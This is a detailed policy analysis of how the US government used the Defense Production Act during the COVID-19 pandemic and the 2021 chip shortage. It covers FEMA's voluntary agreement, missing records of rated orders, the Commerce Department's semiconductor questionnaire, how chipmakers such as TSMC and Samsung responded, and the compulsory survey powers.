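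The government had also rehearsed for a pandemic. In August 2019, HHS, FEMA, the Defense Department and the White House took part in Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated the rapid global spread of a new virus. Participants were unsure how they could use the DPA against shortages of medical supplies. In its report on the exercise, HHS recommended a briefing on the act and a study of how its funding and voluntary-agreement powers might apply in a pandemic. Officials admitted in June 2020 that they had done neither before COVID-19 arrived.

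### The voluntary agreement

In April 2020, FEMA began working on a voluntary agreement with makers and distributors of medical supplies. A committee of companies and agencies would work out where scarce supplies should go, and a FEMA executive would chair it and make the final decisions.

The agreement took effect on August 17, and the first meeting to carry it out was in October. FEMA published the first plan under it, for protective equipment, on December 8, more than eight months after Trump delegated the power. The plan let federal agencies coordinate distribution and collect data from companies to improve their estimates of demand.

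FEMA set up five working groups. The protective equipment group met until spring 2021. The groups on medical devices, test kits and drugs first met that June and finished by August, having found no problems that called for more meetings. The fifth group, on medical gases, focused on oxygen.

In 2021, FEMA officials spoke positively of the agreement, telling GAO that it had given them a list of industry contacts and that they could set up another agreement faster. By 2025, the agreement was no longer active, and officials and industry representatives told GAO that it had come too late to have a meaningful impact and had duplicated other work.

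#### Why it took so long

FEMA blames the delay partly on waiting periods in the DPA itself, including the time allowed for the attorney general's approval. In November 2024, it asked Congress for flexibility on these periods in emergencies. Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, writes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that the department in charge must involve the attorney general, the head of FEMA, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Congress, and publish in the Federal Register, before anyone can start drafting in detail.

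Most of these steps exist because of the antitrust protection, and FEMA got much of the same information in March 2020 without that protection. Six companies distribute about 90 percent of the country's protective equipment and medical supplies. Between March 28 and 30, each signed a memorandum with FEMA and its parent department, promising to share detailed supply chain data and to send at least half of certain shipments to the worst-affected areas. In return, the government paid to fly those shipments in from abroad, which cut the journey from more than a month by sea to about five days. The Justice Department checked the memorandum against antitrust law.

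This deal was narrower than the voluntary agreement. The companies were distributors, not manufacturers, and they were dealing with FEMA rather than negotiating with one another, which probably made antitrust review easier. But it shows that the government could get supply data within days if it had something to offer, and it may partly explain why the later agreement seemed redundant.

Other agencies have made little use of voluntary agreements. FEMA's was the only new one from 2018 to 2024, although the Transportation Department kept up two from the 1980s and 1990s with shipping companies. The Pentagon turned to voluntary agreements in 2026 to ease bottlenecks in munitions. Trump delegated the power to the Pentagon on June 11, in *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (2026). A senior official had been pushing for this for nine months, according to Breaking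 Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep collusion violations through Defense Production Act* (2026). The delegation only let the Pentagon begin the process, and the companies still had to negotiate an agreement.

### Missing records

The government could not easily tell which contracts it had rated, because its procurement database had no field for a priority rating. By the end of September 2020, the database held more than 72,000 contract actions related to COVID-19. GAO could identify only four rated orders among them, all FEMA orders for respirators, and only because contracting officers had chosen to mention the DPA in the description. The White House budget office had told agencies how to label payments for contractors' paid leave during the pandemic, but it gave no such instruction for ratings.

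People outside the government knew even less. In mid-April 2020, the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic* found only six public announcements of official actions under the act. GAO's later list includes 12 rated contracts dated before then.

HHS's delivery records were incomplete too. Besides the gaps for ventilators and respirators, the department blacked out the number of syringes in three rated contracts and gave GAO no detailed delivery figures for those contracts. HHS had announced or reported four other actions but could not supply contracts for them, so GAO left them out of its totals.

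To judge whether the ratings worked, officials would need to know which other orders suppliers had postponed to fill the rated ones, as well as having a complete list of ratings and deliveries. FEMA officials told GAO in 2025 that agencies can't see which orders are postponed. Suppliers have to report when a rated order will be late. Agencies could ask them to report the orders they postpone as well, but that would add paperwork for companies that are already short of time.

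### What has changed since 2020

GAO has made five recommendations in its main reports on the act since 2020. Agencies had acted on three of them by mid-2025, according to GAO.

| Year | Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Budget office should make ratings traceable | Created a web page for COVID-related ratings in July 2021 |
| 2020 | HHS should decide how to use the act to expand domestic medical production | Had taken several steps by March 2023 |
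| 2021 | Development finance agency should account for all costs of its pandemic loan program | Done |
| 2021 | Same agency should plan an evaluation of the program | Refused, saying Defense or HHS was better placed to do it |
| 2025 | FEMA should collect and share lessons about capacity funding | Agreed, with a target date of May 31, 2026 |

The first of these fixes is limited because the page covers only ratings related to COVID-19. Schadlow calls reporting on the act "confusing and fragmented" and says the page's current status is unclear. In March 2026, House members introduced one bill to require a database of actions taken under the act and another to require practice exercises, according to the Congressional Record. Both bills address problems that GAO described in November 2020.

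The 2025 recommendation concerns the Defense Department's experience with Title III, which the other departments lack. The Defense Department has funded production under Title III for more than 30 years. It has learned, for example, to require companies to invest some of their own money, and it monitors some projects for up to five years after the contract ends. FEMA coordinates use of the act across the government and holds regular meetings about it, but GAO found no sign in notes from the 2024 meetings that anyone had shared these lessons. HHS made its first two Title III awards in August and September 2024.

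Staffing has improved, at least on paper. HHS opened a DPA office in June 2020 and trained all its contracting officials in priority ratings in February 2022. By October 2021, FEMA had chosen 10 employees to reinforce its DPA office in an emergency, and the Pentagon now has a permanent office for urgent requests from other departments. Agencies meet monthly to discuss requests for health ratings, which gives them a chance to notice when several companies will compete for the same material.

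Suppliers are harder to reach with a rating. HHS and Defense officials told GAO that companies do not always understand how a rating applies further down the supply chain. The National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, said its members had seen ratings fail to reach lower-level suppliers, partly because vendors did not know they had to pass them on. If the scarce part comes from a supplier the rating has not reached, the rating does not speed it up.

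HHS now trains companies individually when they receive a rated order, and the Defense Department is rewriting its manual to explain flow-down more clearly. The Pentagon's suppliers still have trouble with flow-down after decades of working under ratings, so companies that have never received a rated order would probably make more mistakes.

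## The 2021 request for chip supply data and the power behind it

The federal government had few contracts for the chips in short supply, so the Commerce Department did not know which ones were scarcest, who held them or how many the buyers really needed. In September 2021 it published a questionnaire for chip companies and their customers. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she might use the DPA against companies that did not respond.

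### Why nobody could see the whole chain

The chip in a car's brake controller can pass through several companies before it reaches the carmaker. One company designs the chip, and another, called a foundry, makes it on a silicon wafer. A packaging company, often in a different country, tests the chip and seals it in a protective case. A distributor may then hold it in stock until a parts maker buys it. The parts maker builds the chip into the controller and sells the controller to the carmaker. The foundry may never learn which car its chip ended up in, and the carmaker may not know which foundry it depends on.

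Orders travel back along the same chain, but in a shortage they are a poor guide to demand because buyers inflate them. Suppose two parts makers, A and B, each need 100,000 chips, but the foundry can make only 150,000 and divides them in proportion to orders.

| Orders | A gets | B gets | Shortage the foundry sees | Real shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 100,000, B 100,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
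| A 200,000, B 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| A 200,000, B 200,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 | 250,000 | 50,000 |

If A doubles its order, it gains at B's expense. Once B does the same, neither is better off, and the shortage looks five times as large to the foundry as it really is. The foundry may then build too much capacity if it believes the orders, or too little if it discounts them.

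Chip suppliers and their customers traded accusations in 2021. According to *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* (Leonard, 2021), Raimondo had heard allegations that some customers were buying two or three times what they needed and stockpiling the excess. Customers complained that suppliers had promised them one quantity and then offered half of it.

The Commerce Department had already tried to resolve this through talks. In February 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14017, which started a 100-day review of several supply chains. The resulting report recommended that the department get chip producers and buyers to share more information. The department met for months with companies from different industries, but they disclosed little, and many refused to give the government business data.

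### The 26 questions

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's industrial base surveys, wrote the questionnaire. It wanted answers from American and foreign companies at every level of the supply chain, from equipment suppliers to the final users of chips. The bureau's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) has 13 questions for companies that design, make, package or distribute chips.

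| Subject | What the bureau asked producers for |
|---|---|
| Role | The company's place in the supply chain |
| Technology | The process nodes, materials and types of device it could design or make |
| Sales | Types of chip, their nodes, and annual sales for 2019 to 2021 by expected end use |
| Backlog | The products with the most unfilled orders, last month's sales of each, where they were made and packaged, and each product's top three customers with their shares of sales |
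| Lead times | Days from order to delivery in 2019 and now, in total and for each production step, and which steps other companies carried out |
| Inventory | Usual and current stocks, in days, of finished, half-finished and incoming goods |
| Disruptions | The main problems of the past year |
| Book-to-bill ratio | New orders divided by completed sales, for the past three years |
| Rationing | How the company divided its supply when orders exceeded capacity |
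| Spare capacity | Whether it had any, and what stopped the company from using it |
| Expansion | Plans to add capacity, their timing and the obstacles |
| Purchasing | Changes over three years in how it bought materials and equipment |
| Remedy | The single change that would most increase its supply within six months |

The lead times and inventories could have shown where a bottleneck was. For example, if a company had plenty of half-finished chips but few finished ones, and its packaging time had risen from 20 days to 60, producing more wafers would not have helped its customers.

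The bureau's other 13 questions went to chip buyers.

| Subject | What the bureau asked buyers for |
|---|---|
| Business | The type of company and what it sold |
| Use | What it used chips for |
| Hardest chips to get | Purchases in 2019 and 2021, average monthly orders in 2021, lead times and inventory, how many it would buy in the next six months if supply were unlimited, and how many it expected to get |
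| Disruptions | The main problems of the past year |
| Lost production | Whether it was making less for lack of chips |
| Delays | The share of production it had deferred, delayed, rejected or suspended in the past year |
| Investment | New spending to make chips easier to obtain |
| Size of shortage | The types most lacking, the percentage shortfall and the buyer's view of the cause |
| Purchasing | Changes over three years in how it bought materials and equipment |
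| Remedy | The single change that would most increase its chip purchases within six months |
| Distributors | The share of orders that went through them |
| Commitments | How many months ahead it committed to buy, and whether this differed for scarce chips |
| "Decommits" | Cases where a supplier said it would not deliver what it had promised |

The bureau did not directly ask anyone about ordering the same chips twice. It could still have spotted some padded orders by comparing a buyer's monthly orders with the quantity the buyer said it would take if supply were unlimited. If a company ordered 200,000 chips a month but wanted only 100,000, honest answers would have revealed the difference, but the company could have hidden it by reporting matching figures.

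The bureau needed the producers' customer lists to check a buyer's figures, because it asked buyers to mention suppliers only when explaining a missed delivery. Even complete answers would have left gaps, since the lists covered just three customers for each of the most backlogged products. A foundry's biggest customers are usually chip designers, so tracing a chip from the foundry to a carmaker would also have required the designer's list, and perhaps a distributor's.

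### What companies wanted to keep secret

Some companies were least willing to hand over their customer lists. BNN Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data* reports that several large Asian chipmakers left sensitive customer data out of their answers. A competitor could use such a list to see who depends on whom, and a jump in one customer's orders might reveal an unannounced product. Inventory, orders and sales were sensitive too. *Semiconductor shortages* (Park, 2021), a South Korean account of the request, calls all three internal information.

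A company that wanted to keep part of its answer secret had to file the bureau's form twice through the government's public comment website. In the confidential version, it had to mark each page containing secrets "BUSINESS CONFIDENTIAL" and begin the file name with "BC". The public version omitted the secrets, was marked "PUBLIC" and had a file name beginning with "P". The company also had to explain why the information should stay secret and name the law it relied on. The bureau posted the public versions for anyone to read. It also accepted anonymous answers, though these would have been hard to check against other companies' answers.

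The Bureau of Industry and Security asked chipmakers for their customers' names, but its documents were inconsistent about whether it would keep the answers confidential. The published notice promised to protect confidential material if companies followed the filing instructions. The bureau's *Supporting Statement for Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, sent to the White House budget office two weeks before the notice, makes the same promise in two places. In another, it says that respondents get no assurance of confidentiality and that everything they submit will be open to public review. That passage was probably standard wording for public comments that nobody had adapted for this request.

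### From request to results in 138 days

A federal agency generally needs the budget office's approval before it sends the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The ordinary process includes 90 days of public comment. In *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collections*, Borman (2021) asked the budget office to shorten the process on behalf of the Bureau of Industry and Security. His memo cited idle car plants, rising prices for electronics and appliances, and a Goldman Sachs estimate that the shortage had affected as many as 169 industries. The bureau wanted a decision by September 20, according to its clearance record, *Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021). The bureau gave the public two days to comment.

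| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau sought emergency clearance | September 9, 2021 | |
| Bureau published the questionnaire | September 24, 2021 | 15 |
| Answers due | November 8, 2021 | 45 |
| Department published its results | January 25, 2022 | 78 |

The process took 138 days, almost as long as the 143 days FEMA needed in 2020 to establish its voluntary agreement. The department spent more than half of the 138 days working on the answers after they were due. Faster clearance could have saved two weeks at most.

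The bureau expected 100 responses at four hours each, which at $37 an hour would cost the companies $14,800 in total. It expected its own staff to spend six hours on each response. Four hours seems far too low for a large chipmaker, which would have had to collect lead times and stocks for many products and have lawyers decide what to mark as confidential. The estimate of 100 responses was also too low, since the Department of Commerce received more than 150.

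### Raimondo's threat

On September 23, the day before the bureau published the questionnaire, Raimondo and the White House's chief economic adviser, Brian Deese, met companies. She told Leonard afterward that she did not want to compel anyone, but "if they don't comply, then they'll leave me no choice." In a Reuters interview the same day, which Park quotes, she spoke of "other tools in our tool box that require them to give us data." She repeated the threat on November 8, when the answers were due.

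Leonard noted that it was unclear exactly how Raimondo might use the act. The questionnaire gave her no power to punish a company that ignored it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's September 15 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2021), listed the legal authority as Executive Order 14017 and the respondent's obligation as "Voluntary". To compel answers, the department would have had to start again with an industrial base survey.

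The threat was still credible because the department could begin a survey without Congress, a new presidential order or a declared emergency. The bureau's Office of Technology Evaluation ran both the voluntary request and the compulsory surveys, so it already had the staff and most of the questions.

A compulsory survey would have taken time, though. If the department had waited until November 8 to judge the voluntary answers, then needed 15 days for clearance and given companies 45 days to respond, the compulsory answers would have been due on January 7, 2022, not counting extensions or court fights.

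### What an industrial base survey can compel

The power comes from section 705 of the DPA, which lets the president require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony from "any person", as needed to administer the act. In 2003 Congress added that this authority includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

Before sending a survey, officials must define its scope and purpose and make sure that no adequate and authoritative data are available from another agency. The bureau had in effect already met the latter requirement for chips, because it had described the information in its supporting statement as unavailable from any other public or private source.

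A company would probably have failed if it had objected that a study of missing car chips had little to do with national defense. Chips are in virtually every military system, as Borman noted in the memo, and the bureau's studies also cover "essential civilian requirements", according to the Federal Register's *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015). Even companies far removed from the final product can be required to answer, and the bureau gives the example of a raw material supplier several transactions away.

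The Bureau of Industry and Security's published rules for survey recipients differ from the 2021 request in almost every way that mattered to chip companies.

| | 2021 request | Industrial base survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Anyone who chooses to | Everyone the bureau sends it to, unless exempt |
| Company ignores it | No penalty | Subpoena, then a court order; up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both for a willful refusal |
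| Company gives only totals | Bureau can ask again | Counts as noncompliance |
| Secrecy | Company must mark and justify each secret | Bureau treats every answer as confidential |
| Contract with a customer forbids disclosure | Company risks breaking the contract by answering | Duty to answer overrides the contract |

As with rated orders, a court order is a bigger threat than the fine, because a judge can hold a company in contempt for defying it. Managers would also want to avoid a criminal case, however small the fine.

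A compulsory survey might have suited some of the companies better. An official who willfully discloses an answer faces the same fine and prison term as a company that willfully refuses to answer. The bureau can release an answer only if its head, an under secretary of commerce, decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. A foundry that had promised its customers secrecy could also have told them it had no choice. Because the request was voluntary, the foundry had to weigh those promises against Raimondo's displeasure.

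#### Companies outside the United States

Many of the companies whose data the department wanted were foreign. A US court can enforce a subpoena against any company that is found, resides or does business in its district. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung both had American operations, so the department could have sent them a survey and gone to court if they refused. It is less certain that a judge could have made them produce records kept in Taiwan or South Korea, especially if those governments objected.

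The bureau may exempt a company that has no physical presence in the United States. This limit mattered in the autumn of 2021. Leonard reported that many of the worst delays by then came from COVID-19 outbreaks at chip plants in Malaysia and Vietnam. Multinationals with American offices owned some of these plants, but a purely local packaging company would have been very hard to compel. The Commerce and State departments instead set up an early warning system with US embassies to deal with shutdowns faster.

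#### Why the department asked first

Raimondo said she hoped to avoid compulsion, and a voluntary request had practical advantages. For a survey, the bureau has to identify the right companies and write to each one, whereas any company in the world could respond to a public notice, including those the bureau could not subpoena. Some of the most useful questions also asked for opinions, such as what single change would help most, and a subpoena is a poor way to get a thoughtful answer. Foreign governments would probably also have resented a legal demand for their companies' customer lists.

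Speed was a weaker reason for making the request voluntary. The budget office reviews compulsory surveys as well, so a compulsory survey with emergency clearance could probably have gone out almost as soon as the request did. By asking first, the department risked losing about two months if companies refused.

### Surveys before and since

Compulsory surveys are routine for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which usually conducts them at another agency's request. The 2019 assessment of American chip design and manufacturing was one of its industrial base studies. The bureau's *Industrial Base Surveys and Assessments* page describes another, conducted with the Defense Department as a follow-up to a 2010 study, on what it costs to keep weapons working after suppliers stop making the parts. These studies help agencies plan over several years, while the 2021 questionnaire was meant to help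 with a shortage that was closing factories at the time.

In December 2023 the department announced a compulsory industrial base survey of how American companies obtain legacy chips, meaning those made on older process nodes. It began the survey in January 2024 because it was worried about dependence on Chinese suppliers. The department wanted much the same information as in 2021 about who buys which chips from whom, but this time it surveyed mostly American buyers, who are easier to compel than Asian foundries.

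The latest survey began on November 16, 2026, when the bureau and the Pentagon started sending notices to about 500 manufacturers, suppliers and service providers in additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), they are asking about investment, machine use, software, and supplies of metal powder and other materials. The answers are exempt from public records requests, and the two departments plan to use the combined results to help companies get printed parts approved for military use more easily. They are contacting five times as many organizations as the bureau expected to hear from in 2021.

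The first notices went out 25 days before the DPA's current expiry date of December 11. Section 705 lets the president use its powers for two years after the act ends, but the act's expiry clause also covers section 705. If Congress lets the act lapse, a company whose answer is not yet due could therefore argue that it no longer has to give one. The government could still prosecute a company that broke the law before the lapse.

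## How chip companies responded and what the data changed

On September 30, 2021, six days after the Commerce Department published its questionnaire, TSMC assured its clients that it would not reveal their information to the US government, Taiwan News reported. TSMC had more than half of the world market for contract chipmaking, so the department could hardly trace the shortage without its data. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all answered by the November 8 deadline, but each left out some of the information the department most wanted.

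### From refusal to partial answers

On October 2, Taiwan's economy ministry said the island's chipmakers would not give up trade secrets without their customers' consent. On October 6, TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, told reporters that the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). She also said TSMC was still deciding how to respond. That week, an opposition leader in Taiwan's parliament asked whether TSMC could stay competitive if it gave Washington everything, and an investor petitioned a Taiwanese court to stop the company from naming its customers to foreign governments.

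South Korea's government objected to the request. Its trade minister raised it with the US Trade Representative in Paris on October 5, Park reports, and the next day the trade ministry complained publicly that the questions were too broad and covered business secrets.

Later in October a Commerce Department spokesperson said that Intel, General Motors, the German chipmaker Infineon and South Korea's SK Hynix planned to be "very forthcoming", Just Auto reported. The spokesperson added that whether the department compelled companies to answer would depend on how many responded and how good their data were. The same week, South Korea's industry minister, Moon Sung-wook, told a parliamentary committee that Korean companies would submit whatever they could without breaking customer contracts or Korean law.

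As of October 26, TSMC said it was still considering how to respond but would "never provide our confidential client information", according to Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021).

In the two weeks before the deadline, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo phoned the chief executives of the major chip producers, including TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. She told Shepardson (2021) that all of them had promised "robust and complete data flows". She later recalled in Marketplace's *Easing the chip shortage means moving manufacturing to the U.S* (2021) that she had told the executives the department would use the DPA to require their data if they did not send it.

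### What the companies filed

TSMC filed three documents on November 5, two of them confidential. The third, a public questionnaire, gave each chip type's share of production and the company's revenue for 2019 and 2020, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021). The questionnaire omitted customer names, inventories and the main bottlenecks. TSMC may have given the department some of this information confidentially, but it said no part of its response contained customer-specific information.

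The Korean companies filed on November 8. The week before, two sources had told Reuters that Samsung and SK Hynix planned to leave out detail, Lee reported. Both companies did so.

| Company | Position before the deadline | What it reportedly did |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Would never provide confidential client information | Filed without customer-specific information |
| Samsung | Planned to leave out detail | Filed without customer data or inventory levels, and marked everything confidential |
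| SK Hynix | "Very forthcoming", according to the Commerce Department | Filed minimal data, with inventory by industry and not by product |
| General Motors | "Very forthcoming", according to the Commerce Department | Filed |
| Hyundai and Kia | Consulted the South Korean government | Did not file |

The details on the Korean companies come from Kim's *US May Increase Pressure for Additional Semiconductor Data*. SK Hynix answered the question about inventory with figures that were not much help, because a total for computer chips does not show whether the company had too many of one memory chip and none of another.

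The department seems to have known about some of these gaps in advance. Samsung said it had withheld customer information because of its contracts, and had consulted the department first, Bloomberg reported. The day before the deadline, South Korea's finance ministry said the country's companies had been negotiating with the United States over how much to submit, according to The Japan Times.

On deadline day, Caixin found that 23 companies had filed through the government's public website. Kim counted 67 submissions in a report published slightly later. The department eventually received more than 150, so many companies probably answered at the last minute or late.

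### What they were protecting

Companies most often gave customer contracts as their reason. Apple alone accounted for a quarter of TSMC's sales. If TSMC had broken a confidentiality promise to one client, the others would have had reason to doubt that their own secrets were safe.

The data could also have weakened a company's position in price negotiations. *Seoul moves to mediate after Korean chipmakers fall under US pressure*, a Korean business newspaper article carried by Daum News, gave the example of Qualcomm, one of Samsung's largest foundry customers. If Qualcomm's share of Samsung's foundry business leaked, TSMC would learn where its rival was vulnerable, and Qualcomm might demand better terms. Inventory data is sensitive for a similar reason, because a buyer who knows that a memory maker has two months of unsold chips can wait for the price to fall.

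The same newspaper suggested that the U.S. government might use the answers to press Korean companies to invest more in the United States. SK Hynix was an obvious target because it had factories only in South Korea and China.

Chinese commentators worried about sanctions. Xi Chen, of a Peking University institute, said the data could help Washington target sanctions more precisely, according to Che's *Semiconductor giant TSMC’s decision to cooperate with Washington’s chip data request*. On October 27, Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office said it would monitor what it called TSMC's forced compromise, according to the Global Times article *TSMC must not compromise to US government’s order* (2021).

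TSMC had some reason to care, since customers in mainland China provided 17 percent of its revenue in 2020. But North American customers provided 62 percent, so it had more to lose by defying Washington. An analyst quoted in South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC’s compliance* saw little threat to China in the filing, because the forecast TSMC submitted was already public. Another doubted that any Chinese state-owned institution was among TSMC's top three customers. But the department had asked for the top three customers of each heavily backlogged product, so even a fairly small client could be listed.

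### What the department found

The U.S. Department of Commerce published *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* on January 25, 2022. The report's main figures came from different kinds of evidence.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Median demand was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019 | Chips that responding buyers highlighted |
| Buyers' median inventory fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021 | Chips that responding buyers found hardest to get |
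| Chip factories ran at over 90 percent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021 | A 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association |
| Wafer production capacity was the main bottleneck | Companies' answers |
| The shortage would last at least six more months | Companies' expectations |

The inventory figure made it clear why brief closures in Asia were stopping production in America. Suppose a plant in Malaysia shuts for 14 days and its American customer has no other source. The customer can keep working if it has 40 days of chips in stock, but with only 5 days' worth it stands idle for 9 days.

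The answers also identified the types of chip in shortest supply and the process nodes involved.

| Type of chip | Examples of scarce nodes, in nanometers | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontrollers | 40, 90, 150, 180, 250 | Cars, medical devices |
| Analog | 40, 130, 160, 180, 800 | Power management, image sensors, radio |
| Optoelectronic | 65, 110, 180 | Sensors, switches |

All of these are old technologies. TSMC was already mass-producing chips at 5 nanometers, and a factory built for those cannot simply switch to making 180-nanometer microcontrollers.

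Some respondents blamed other parts of the supply chain, such as packaging and testing, raw materials, and the substrates on which manufacturers mount chips. Companies sometimes waited twice as long as before for the most sought-after chips, and occasionally a year, according to Swanson and Edmondson (2022), *Commerce Dept survey uncovers ‘alarming’ chip shortages in the US*.

### What the answers could and couldn't show

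The demand and inventory figures describe the scarcest chips, because buyers chose to highlight those. Suppose a company uses nine kinds of chip, and its supplies of them would last 3, 4, 5, 30, 36, 40, 45, 50 and 60 days. If it reports only the three scarcest, the median is 4 days, but the median for all nine is 36.

The department's focus was reasonable, since one missing chip can stop a production line. But officials dropped the qualification when they summarized the results. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Raimondo Announces Results of Request for Information on Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Raimondo wrote that the median inventory "of chips" had fallen to less than five days, as if the figure covered all chips. The department's press release also listed the 90 percent utilization figure among the request's findings, although it came from the industry association.

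The 17 percent rise in demand is harder to interpret because the department did not explain how it measured demand. If it counted orders, companies that ordered the same chips twice would have inflated the figure.

Raimondo said the answers showed no evidence of hoarding (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*). The low inventories support her claim for the companies that answered and the chips they reported. But a company hoarding scarce chips had good reason to ignore a voluntary questionnaire or report on other chips, and the department could not easily have caught it without the foundries' customer lists.

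The evidence on wafer capacity is stronger. Chip buyers and producers had different interests, and the utilization data matched what both groups said. But producers hoping for factory subsidies had a reason to emphasize the lack of factories.

### What changed afterward

The department promised to work with industry on the scarcest nodes "in the coming weeks" and to look into unusually high prices. Bloomberg's *Biden Team Says Global Chip Shortage to Stretch Through 2022* reported Raimondo as saying that brokers seemed to be charging these prices, especially to carmakers and medical device makers. There seems to be no public account of what either effort achieved. The department had conceded that the private sector was "best positioned" to deal with the immediate shortage.

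Some companies may have benefited from answering the request. Raimondo told Marketplace that many companies that had hesitated to share details said the exercise had helped them find things to improve. Her account is secondhand, and she ran the request. She also credited the administration's meetings with industry for a partnership between Ford and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. The companies had announced the partnership by early December 2021, before the findings were published, so the findings cannot have prompted it.

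#### The case for subsidies

The administration used the findings mainly to lobby Congress for $52 billion to support American chip production. The Senate had approved the money in June 2021, but the House had not. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, urged Congress to act. House Democrats introduced their own 2,900-page bill the same evening.

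Congress passed the CHIPS Act later in 2022, providing more than $50 billion over six years, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. Supporters got some useful figures from the questionnaire, but the proposal came before it, and House leaders were already preparing their bill when the results came out.

The findings did not prove that the subsidies were necessary, as Design And Reuse's *How to Interpret Chip Supply Chain Data* noted at the time. A lack of wafer capacity is a reason to build factories somewhere, and companies were already building them. The industry association expected companies to invest nearly $150 billion worldwide in 2021, and they had never before invested more than $115 billion in a year. Intel said it would expand its planned Ohio site even without federal money, though more slowly and on a smaller scale, according to IndustryWeek's *Commerce Dept.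 Sounds Alarm on Scarce Semiconductor Supply* (2022).

Raimondo's better argument was about where chips were made. She told Marketplace that chips were cheaper to make in Asia and that the United States made none of the most sophisticated ones, which its military needed. That argument did not depend on the questionnaire, whose examples of scarce chips all used 40-nanometer or older technology. The Senate bill set aside only $2 billion specifically for these older types.

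#### When the shortage eased

Car production had begun to recover before the department received most of its answers. S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is - mostly - over for the auto industry* (2023) estimates how many vehicles carmakers worldwide failed to build because they lacked chips.

| Period | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| 2021 | More than 9.5 million, including 3.5 million from July to September |
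| 2022 | 3 million |
| January to June 2023 | About 524,000 |

The worst quarter for losses ended six days after the department published the questionnaire. Losses then fell, but the questionnaire had little to do with the decline. Demand for phones and computers cooled, and some chipmakers moved capacity to car chips. Supplies also became more predictable, so carmakers could plan around the chips they had, and many put them into their most profitable models.

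Chip supply recovered unevenly. Electronic Design reported that processors and memory chips for PCs piled up in 2022 while analog, power and simpler logic chips stayed scarce. TechInsights' *Automotive Semiconductor Lead Times* found that in the last quarter of 2023, eight categories of car chip had lead times below the pre-pandemic level of 16 weeks, but five did not. S&P Global Mobility still saw too little investment in older nodes.

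The subsidies came too late to explain any of this. Intel did not expect its first Ohio factories to start production until 2025.

### Why the government didn't move chips to carmakers

The administration came under pressure to use the DPA's stronger powers well before the questionnaire. In February 2021, Senators Rubio and Coons, who are from opposite parties, wrote to President Biden urging him to use the act to "incentivize or, if necessary, require" American companies to keep their chipmaking capacity (Rubio and Coons 2021). Carmakers also discussed the act with the White House, though many industry officials privately doubted that it would work.

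By May the administration was leaning against redirecting chips. A senior official said that giving more to carmakers "would result in fewer chips for others", including makers of laptops and pacemakers (Shalal, Hunnicutt and Shepardson, 2021, *Facing chips shortage, Biden may shelve blunt tool used in COVID fight*). Raimondo made the same argument in December. Medical device makers had told her that their products mattered as much as cars, and she joked that the only thing everyone agreed on was that video games mattered less.

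Geography was a bigger obstacle. More than 80 percent of chip production was in Asia, and the United States had about 12 percent of world capacity. If the government had redirected a tenth of American capacity to car chips, it would have moved just over 1 percent of world capacity. This might still have helped carmakers, who needed particular cheap parts, but only if American factories could make them. The government could not count on enforcing a priority rating at a foundry in Taiwan, and TSMC's first Arizona factory was not due to begin mass production until 2024.

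American officials instead had to appeal to Taiwan and other governments to increase production for US buyers. By October TSMC said it had raised its output of car chips and given carmakers some priority. The government therefore got part of what a priority rating would have required, without having to decide publicly whose orders should wait.

Full factories limited what a priority rating under the Defense Production Act could achieve. A plant already running at more than 90 percent of capacity had little room for extra work, since it also needed time for maintenance. Giving one customer's order priority would mostly have delayed another customer's chips. The rated order would also have been slow to fill, because chip orders took three or four months to ship even before the pandemic.

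There was still a reasonable case for intervening, because a missing part worth a few dollars could hold up an entire car. Diverting a small number of chips from laptops or game consoles might have kept several plants open. But officials would have needed to know which chips to move and which customers could spare them. They had no list of the scarcest nodes until January 2022, when car production was already recovering, and even then they had no good record of who was receiving the chips, because companies had left out information.

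A similar dispute arose in 2026, when AI data centers were absorbing much of the supply of memory chips. In June, nine trade groups asked the Trump administration to help increase supplies for other industries, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trade groups warn US gov't of strain in chip supply*. A month later, the chip industry group SEMI warned that intervention would only make the shortage worse (Constantin, 2026, *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*). SEMI's members have an interest in preventing government involvement in their orders, but the Biden administration had reached a similar conclusion about car chips.

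### Did the threat work?

The threat probably increased the number of responses. Months of meetings had produced little data, but nearly every major chip producer responded within weeks of Raimondo's warning. TSMC, which had been weighing whether to respond, filed early.

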